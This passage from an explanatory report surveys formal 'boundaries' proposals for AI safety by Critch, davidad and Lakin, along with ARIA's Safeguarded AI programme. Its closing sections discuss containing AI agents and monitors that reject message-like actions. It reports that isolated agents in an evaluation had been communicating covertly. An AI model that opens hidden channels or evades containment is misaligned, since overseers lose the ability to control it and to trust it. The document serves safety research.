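| Counterfactuals in decision theory | Say what would have happened if a system had acted differently | The active boundary is the part to change |
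| Mesa-optimizers | Keep a trained model that is itself an optimiser to the aims of its training | Treat the simplified concepts people think with as something the model mustn't break |
| Preference plasticity | Say what alignment means when people's preferences change | Changing someone's preferences requires her to open her boundary |
| Unscoped consequentialism | Stop a system using any means that serve its goal | Give it a scope of work as well as a goal |

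Critch uses the example of an electrician to explain that the scope of a job limits its methods as well as its results. The electrician may enter a customer's home for repairs she has agreed to, but he may not sneak in and unplug her heater, even if that would prevent a fault, or make her thermostat send emails from her account.

Corrigibility concerns people changing an AI system, while preference plasticity includes the reverse, AI systems changing people. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for updating beliefs, but we have no comparable rule for updating preferences that we could give a system. Critch looks for clues to such a rule in embryos, whose cells open channels to one another while they build a body together.

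These proposals are still sketches. The criterion "enough to keep a living system working" is useful only once someone has specified which system and how well it must work.

Critch also suggests why AI systems might come to respect boundaries. He thinks that colonies of quite different living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting them, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone. He calls this speculation. As a human precedent, he cites the Belmont Report, an American code of research ethics that requires scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they study.

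### davidad's use of boundaries

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, gave boundaries a place in a complete plan for AI safety. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposes separating three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together. People and AI services first build a model of the world that people can understand, and write down in its terms what they want and don't want. Another system searches for a plan that does well in the model, and others carry it out after a program has established that it meets the safety conditions. Where people can't justify a single probability, the model contains a range, and the plan has to meet the conditions across the whole range.

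All this requires safety conditions that people can state. davidad's *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that we can find a set of understandable features of possible futures such that an existential catastrophe is unlikely if they all stay near zero, and that a system could feasibly keep them there. He was optimistic about this largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries.

This requires much less than teaching an AI system human values. In remarks collected in Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), davidad said that such a system could save people from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket.

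In a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, davidad gave three aims for boundaries: to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

In reply to a reader of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), davidad defined what it means to "pierce" a boundary. The definition compares two models of a person and her surroundings. In the first, they affect each other only through her boundary. The second is the best model that has the same coordinates but allows any influence across the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model worse, relative to the second, than it would have been without the action. For example, if ordinary leaks already make the first model 0.02 bits per step worse than the second, and an AI system's action widens the gap to 0.5, the action adds 0.48 bits per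 step.

davidad applied this to the reader's test cases:

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all her food sources | Almost surely not | Safety needs separate goals for this |
| Withholding a cure from her | Definitely not | Omitting a benefit isn't a counterfactual impact |
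| Enclosing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets |
| Offering her a bad trade that an advertisement has primed her to accept | Definitely not | It exploits her tendencies without corrupting them |
| Showing her the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect is within the normal range of human influence |

The second row shows why davidad wants separate rules requiring AI systems to provide clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere, because a rule based only on counting boundary breaches would not require it.

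The third row is hard to reconcile with the claim about pandemics. If withholding a cure breaches no boundary, a system that only avoids breaches can let a natural epidemic spread. To stop the epidemic, it needs davidad's more ambitious goal of *defending* people's boundaries, which could require it to act against whoever threatens them. One of Lakin's critics raised the example of killing Hitler in 1940, and Lakin wondered whether the theory would need a rule to minimise the total number of violations. He disliked this idea because it was so close to utilitarianism.

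### Lakin's definition of a violation

In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin writes that "boundary violations are infiltration across human Markov blankets". Infiltration is Critch's measure of influence that reaches the inside without passing through the senses. Lakin thinks this definition could cover most, if not all, active harm from AI. For example, murder breaches a physical boundary, and mind control breaches an informational one.

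Lakin accepts that real people's boundaries leak. Viruses get in and brain waves get out, but people try to reduce the leakage, and someone who could easily improve her immunity would do so. He claims only that an intact boundary keeps a person safe, meaning alive and in control of what is inside it, not that her life will go well.

People may need more than an intact boundary even to stay alive. One critic imagines AI systems that take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the systems never touch anyone. Lakin replies that if the systems had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft. This may be right, but it adds agreements to the theory, and the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't include them.

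### Three harms under both definitions

This comparison is the report's own, and none of the people it discusses has endorsed it. It applies Critch's measures and a Cartesian frame to three things that could happen to the same woman.

| Event | Infiltration and exfiltration | Cartesian frame |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen enters through her skin | Infiltration rises | She loses options |
| A message persuades her | No change | No change |
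| A model predicts her | Exfiltration rises if the information bypassed her actions | Her options and her circumstances no longer vary independently |

Suppose that on one day in ten a pathogen enters a woman's body through a scratch she can't feel and makes her ill the next day. Someone who knew the complete state of her body and senses would give illness a probability of 0.1. Someone who could also see the pathogen outside would know for certain whether she would become ill. Infiltration is therefore 0.47 bits, the uncertainty removed by seeing outside her body.

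That number depends on how unpredictable the infection is, so a mild rash and a fatal fever score the same. If the pathogen comes one day in a thousand, infiltration falls to about 0.01 bits. If it comes every day, infiltration is zero, because her illness can be predicted without observing the pathogen. davidad's version seems to avoid this last problem if someone fits the model of her to normal conditions beforehand, because the model then predicts that she'll be healthy and is badly wrong when she falls ill.

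In a frame, the same infection looks like this:

| | No pathogen | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Go to work | at work | ill in bed |
| Stay at home | at home | ill in bed |

If we keep only the first column, she controls whether she is at work, but if we keep only the second, her two rows become the same option and she loses that control. The frame shows this loss but not that the pathogen came through her skin.

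A Cartesian frame would show that a woman loses options if someone encloses her house in concrete, even though infiltration across her skin would be zero because she would learn about the concrete by seeing it. A frame can also represent the loss of her food or water, which davidad has to cover with separate rules. But a passenger who takes the last seat on her train also removes an option, so someone still has to decide which options matter.

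For the second event, suppose an AI system sends her one of two messages with equal probability, each urging her to vote a different way. She votes as the message urges nine times in ten. The system's choice and her vote share 0.53 bits of information, so the system influences her strongly. Infiltration is still zero, because all of that influence passes through her eyes, and once we know what she read, the system's choice doesn't help us predict her vote.

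The message doesn't change the frame either. Whatever she reads, the frame has a row for each way she could vote, and it doesn't specify which row she will pick. We could delete a row if we thought nobody could resist such a message, but we'd be relying on our own judgement about persuasion. davidad calls persuasion a weak point of the boundaries concept and asks for additional criteria against psychological harm.

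In the third event, a shop has a model that predicts how much she will pay for a coat.

| | Price is £60 | Price is £100 |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay £100 | buys at £60 | buys at £100 |
| She would pay only £60 | buys at £60 | doesn't buy |

Lakin treats this sort of prediction as exfiltration and compares it to mind-reading. But Critch's measure of exfiltration depends on how the shop got the information, not on what it does with it. If the shop scanned her brain and read her limit correctly nine times in ten, exfiltration would be 0.53 bits at the moment of the scan, assuming both limits were equally likely beforehand. When the shop later used the result to set a price, exfiltration would be zero, because the information would already be outside her. If the shop had instead learned her limit from past purchases, exfiltration would be zero throughout, because the information would have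 come out through her actions.

The shop's use of its prediction shows up in the frame. If the prediction is always right, the shop charges £100 in the first row and £60 in the second, so two of the four cells never occur. As in Newcomb's problem, we can fix the table by making the columns the shop's pricing policies. If the only policy left is "charge the most she'll pay", she controls the price by being willing or unwilling to pay £100. By Garrabrant's theorem, she can then no longer observe the price, meaning she can't make her choice depend on it.

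Lakin similarly told davidad that someone who could simulate a person from a detailed brain scan would no longer see that person as sovereign, and the idea of a boundary would stop making sense. davidad hopes an AI system could use boundaries to identify people, and then treat them as players in a cooperative game even when it can predict everything they will do. In effect, he would have the system keep a frame with all of a person's rows, including those it knows she won't choose.

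### When the person agrees

Surgeons and attackers both cut through the skin, and davidad worries that an overzealous protector might stop an operation. Critch distinguishes acceptable crossings from violations by whether the organism's own decision rule led it to open its boundary, as when two paramecia exchange DNA. davidad thinks Critch's full idea of "boundary protocols" would be strictly better than his own rule if it worked, but he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

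Cartesian frames suggest one ingredient, though this too is the report's own suggestion. We can say that a crossing needs to be *preventable*.

| | Surgeon who asks | Surgeon who doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | operation | operation |
| Refuse | no operation | operation |

The patient controls whether the operation happens if she has the first surgeon, but she can't prevent the operation if she might get the second. An unconscious patient's frame has only one row, meaning she has only one option, but her frame from the week before, when she signed the form, had two.

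She could have prevented the operation, but that doesn't mean she consented to it. The first column would be the same if someone had lied to her about the operation. Lakin himself says that consent doesn't always cancel a violation.

Some people, such as infants, can't give consent in any form, so a theory that protects only those who can refuse would give them very little protection. One reader of Critch's post asked at what age a child's boundaries are complete, since she had none before conception, and how a dying person's boundaries fade as she loses agency. He thought we should ask which boundaries suit a situation instead of assuming closed ones by default.

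The same problem arises with cells, which cannot give consent. As a commenter on Lakin's work pointed out, viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. Without mentioning preferences, it is hard to say why a virus violates the cell's boundary and a nutrient doesn't. Critch could answer that a cell keeps following its old decision rule after it takes in sugar, but not after infection. This works only if we restrict the possible rules, since otherwise the cell's old rule could include "make copies of the virus when infected".

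### When the proper channel is enough

A boundary guarantees that outside influence reaches a person through her senses. One commenter replied to Lakin that this "doesn't help very much", because a clever enough system could take control of her through what she sees and hears. He added that she could even cause this herself, by modelling her surroundings in such detail that something harmful in the model took over her thinking. His only low-level technical solution was to live inside a sealed computation that takes no input until its inhabitants have matured enough to handle it.

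davidad's remedy is less drastic. Autonomous superhuman systems could be forbidden to communicate with people at all, with AI supervisors of roughly human ability rejecting any proposed action that reads as a message. This would prevent much of what people want from AI, and one reader thought it politically impossible, since companies and governments profit from persuasive systems. Closing the side channels still has some value, since a filter on messages is of little use if influence can go around it.

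Another critic argued that an enemy could hurt a person without affecting him at all, by creating minds he would care about and secretly making them suffer. We can patch the definition to cover this case, but a clever AI system that wanted to hurt the person would think of cases that no human had patched. The critic concluded that it is better to avoid building a system that wants to hurt him, and suggested giving each person a say in which preferences about that person the system adopts. He acknowledged that boundaries might still help against less capable systems.

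### How a system would find the boundaries

Lakin suggests that an AI system could find people's Markov blankets by causal discovery, which means inferring a causal graph from data and experiments. He asked a researcher in the field whether this could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as "yeah possibly". So far, programs designed to find agents or blankets have used simulations.

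davidad's plan needs less discovery. In his reply to Lakin's readers, he says that boundaries divide a causal model rather than physical space. People would help to build that model, so they could mark themselves in it, and he considers having an AI system interpret an existing model as an alternative to building boundaries in from the start. But a person marked correctly in the model could still be wrong in the world, for example if the model had no variable for a channel that affects her.

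Someone also has to choose whose boundaries count. Lakin notes that people don't value most of the possible Markov blankets. One commenter wanted to give weight to friendships, families and companies as well, and asked how a formula could naturally give most of the weight to individuals. Lakin asked why we shouldn't just set those weights by hand. That would be simpler, but the commenter asked about dogs, and about people left off a handwritten list.

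### Where the work stands in late 2026

Lakin helped organise two workshops in 2024. Critch, Garrabrant, davidad, Demski and Beck were among those who attended the first, in February. The second, in April, was meant to develop the mathematics for real applications. Many of its participants were category theorists, who study how mathematical structures fit together.

Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) is a participant's account of the second workshop. After one talk, a small group listed every word and symbol the speaker had used, and found that each member had been translating them into a different mathematical framework. They had come to argue about "boundary violation" but had not yet agreed on what "system" meant. The participant proposed that organisers of future workshops settle the meaning of such terms in advance. davidad also thought the existing definition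 inadequate because it relies on a single clock for the whole world, and preferred to order events by which can cause which.

By then davidad had moved his plan to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

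The programme has since changed direction. In May 2026, its new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. It will first apply these tools to cybersecurity.

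Ammann's thesis doesn't use people's boundaries as a safety specification. Its nearest equivalent is a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This keeps davidad's counterfactual comparison but leaves open what counts as harm. She wants the people affected to deliberate about that, so the specification would again depend on the preferences Critch hoped to avoid.

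As of October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists davidad as a technical adviser and gives the budget as £59 million. The programme's eight new cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents, the first of Critch's eight problems. Boundaries are easier to use for containment than for protecting people, because engineers build the channels themselves and can require a cryptographic key for each. They still have to check that the system has no other channels. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 had been communicating.

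ARIA is accepting applications for further projects until 31 October 2026 and plans to announce its decisions on 30 November. The programme ends in late 2027. Work on people's boundaries continues mostly outside the programme, in online posts. Two of these posts, from March and June 2026, cite Critch's definition.
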